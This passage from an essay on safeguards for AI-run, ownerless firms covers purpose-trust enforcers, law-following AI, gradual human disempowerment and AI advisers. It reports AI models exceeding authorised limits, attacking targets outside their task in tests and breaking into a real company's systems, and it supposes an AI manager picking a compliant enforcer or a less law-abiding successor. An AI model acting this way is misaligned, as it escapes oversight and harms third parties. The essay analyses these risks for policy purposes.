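
The Cayman purpose trust is the closest match. English courts traditionally refused to uphold most trusts for non-charitable purposes because nobody could ask a judge to enforce them. A 1997 Cayman law solved this by requiring an enforcer. Only an enforcer can sue the trustees, so people who benefit from the trust cannot sue unless they are also enforcers. Such a trust could hold all the shares in an AI-run firm, which would give the firm a purpose and someone to enforce that purpose, without an owner who takes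 the profits.

The arrangement depends heavily on a single enforcer, who has to notice that the firm has broken its promise, afford a lawyer, and be willing to sue an organisation that may be paying the enforcer's fee. If the AI manager chooses the next enforcer, it can pick someone who never complains. It would be safer to have several enforcers, chosen by a court or a patients' group and paid from a fund the firm doesn't control. They would also need full access to the firm's records, and probably an AI system of their own to read them.

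Public officials have more power than a private enforcer, but they have more organisations to watch. Pennsylvania's attorney general intervened in the sale of Hershey after the town protested. If a program quietly stopped translating hospital leaflets, there might be no protest to alert officials.

### Managers that obey the law

An enforcer can act only after something has gone wrong. To prevent violations, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers build AI agents to comply with a broad set of laws, including the core of criminal and constitutional law, even when the people they work for order them not to. They call the alternative "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their employers and will commit crimes for them.

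Unlike a manager that cares only about profit, one designed to follow the law would obey a ban on dumping solvent even if nobody would catch it. But it might still evaporate the solvent if that was legal, unless its designers had also taught it to respect the law's purpose.

Obeying the law wouldn't make a firm useful either. The steel company and the robot maker could respect every contract and pay every tax without ever producing anything a person wanted. Law-following AI is better at preventing harm than at ensuring that people benefit, so it works best when the law also requires firms to pay people. Firms that can't break the law would also have a strong reason to lobby, since changing a law would be the only way to do what it forbids.

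Evidence from 2026 suggests that developers can't yet rely on their best models to stay within instructions, let alone laws. In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

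The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with some of OpenAI's safeguards against hacking turned off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs.

These were hacking tests, and because safeguards were missing, the figures are a poor guide to how often the released model would misbehave. A shop manager also has fewer reasons to attack a computer network. But according to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra made the most money in the vending machine simulation without ever lying. Its honesty there evidently didn't guarantee restraint elsewhere, so a firm that had tested its AI manager only on prices and refunds would know little about what the manager might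 do with access to a rival's servers.

Some evidence comes from outside simulations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

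One encouraging fact about GPT-6.1 Astra is that people tested it, disliked the results and kept it from the public. In an ownerless firm, the AI manager might have to choose its own successor, and it might select for higher profits and miss or accept that the successor was less law-abiding.

### When states no longer need their citizens

Public funds, taxes, enforcers and laws all rely on a state that wants to use them for people's benefit. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that states will continue to want this. They argue that people influence states by voting, and also because states need them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. This need gives even dictators a reason to keep their populations educated and reasonably content.

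In their account, this second kind of influence is much of what has kept states serving their citizens. States that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under authoritarian governments and became democracies about two generations later. A state funded by taxes from AI-run firms could neglect its citizens, as some oil states have. It might not need human soldiers or police either, because it could build machines that would follow an order to fire on a crowd, which soldiers sometimes refuse to do.

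The argument casts doubt on solving the problem with taxes and a basic income. A government has to worry about its citizens' cooperation while they fund it, but that dependence reverses if it supports them instead, leaving them to rely on its goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who relied on the economy to serve them now have to rely on the state. Even if a 4 percent capital tax were collected in full every year, the government could spend less and less of it on the public.

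Norway is a partial counterexample. It has remained a democracy since it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and has saved much of the money in a public fund. But it was a democracy before then, and its government still needs people to pay taxes, run hospitals and serve in the army. Alaska's residents can vote too, yet their dividend shrank when politicians needed the money for something else. Neither case shows what a government would do if it needed nothing from its people.

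Kulveit and colleagues recommend limits on what AI systems may own, mandatory human oversight of important decisions, and higher taxes on AI revenue, with some of the money going to keep people employed in important sectors. They expect these measures to do little more than delay the problem. The more a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that enforces it may fall behind one that doesn't. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing the problem altogether.

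### What good advice could do

The most serious objection to this argument is that people would see the danger and act. Before shareholders gave up the right to dismiss an AI manager, they could ask an AI adviser whether they would ever get it back. Voters could ask whether a new law would leave them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. If the advisers were honest and at least as capable as the managers, people couldn't gradually lose control without noticing.

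People don't need much public spirit to reject an arrangement that would leave them powerless. Shareholders want to keep their dividends, directors their seats, and presidents their offices. Companies also exist to serve their shareholders, who gain nothing from a company that takes their money and pushes them aside. On this view, AI systems could make nearly every business decision without people losing any control, as long as people still decided how to spend the profits.

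Pessimists reply that people can know about a danger and still be unable to avoid it. Suppose two companies ask their AI systems to make them as powerful as possible, but only one adds that its human directors must stay in charge. The other company's system has more options, so that company may win. Pessimists also doubt that presidents and chief executives are as free as the objection assumes, because leaders who defy their organisations' interests tend to lose their jobs. An honest adviser might tell a prime minister exactly what was wrong, but also that she would lose the next election if she fixed it.

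The strength of this reply depends on how much of a disadvantage human control is. Suppose it reduces a firm's growth from 10 percent a year to 9.5. If firms without human control start with 1 percent of all capital, they will need about 1,000 years to reach half. People would have plenty of time to tax them or close them down. But if requiring human approval meant losing a war that machines could win in an afternoon, governments would be under much more pressure to drop the requirement. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore seems stronger for armies than for battery companies.

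*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The interruptions of 2026 give some reason to question that assumption. A company that withholds its newest model because the model doesn't stay within its limits has accepted a commercial cost to keep control, at least for a while.

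The objection about advisers is a convincing reason to think that some people would stay in control, but a much weaker reason to think that everyone else would. The rulers of an oil state can be very well advised and still neglect their citizens. A president who followed excellent advice on how to keep power might build a loyal machine army and then no longer need voters. Someone who owned no shares and lived on a basic income could have an equally good adviser and still have no power to change anything.

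The objection also assumes that there is somebody to advise. Shareholders can ask whether they are losing control of their firm and act on the answer. In an ownerless firm, nobody has both an interest in the answer and the right to replace the manager. The prospect of better AI advisers therefore strengthens the case for making sure that every firm has human owners who can use them.

### Which safeguards depend on others

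None of the five safeguards works alone:

| Safeguard | What it needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Shares or a public fund | Votes that can replace managers, and courts that enforce them |
| A basic income | Shares or taxes to pay for it |
| Taxes | Accurate accounts, and a government that spends the money on people |
| A purpose clause | An enforcer who can see the records, and a court that can seize assets |
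| Law-abiding AI managers | Laws that protect people, and someone outside the firm who can test and replace the manager |

A basic income depends the most on other measures, because it only distributes money that something else has to raise. It should probably come last, after people have secured a source of income that politicians can't easily redirect. Purpose clauses are useful for particular firms, but thousands of them would need thousands of attentive enforcers.

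Almost all the other safeguards depend on reliable AI. Tax inspectors need it to read the accounts of firms that make a million decisions a day, and voters and shareholders need it for honest advice. If the same model inspected the accounts, gave the advice and managed the firms, one flaw could make all three fail, so these jobs should go to systems from different developers.

Many of the other safeguards also rely on the power to dismiss a manager, and people are most likely to keep that power if they secure it while states and firms still need human labor. A country that set up a public fund today could give it voting shares, protect both the fund's principal and the citizens' dividend in the constitution, and let any citizen sue if the dividend wasn't paid. It could also require the fund to replace the AI managers of a few randomly chosen firms every year, even when nothing was wrong.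 The replacements would cost money, but they would show whether the fund could still dismiss a manager in practice.
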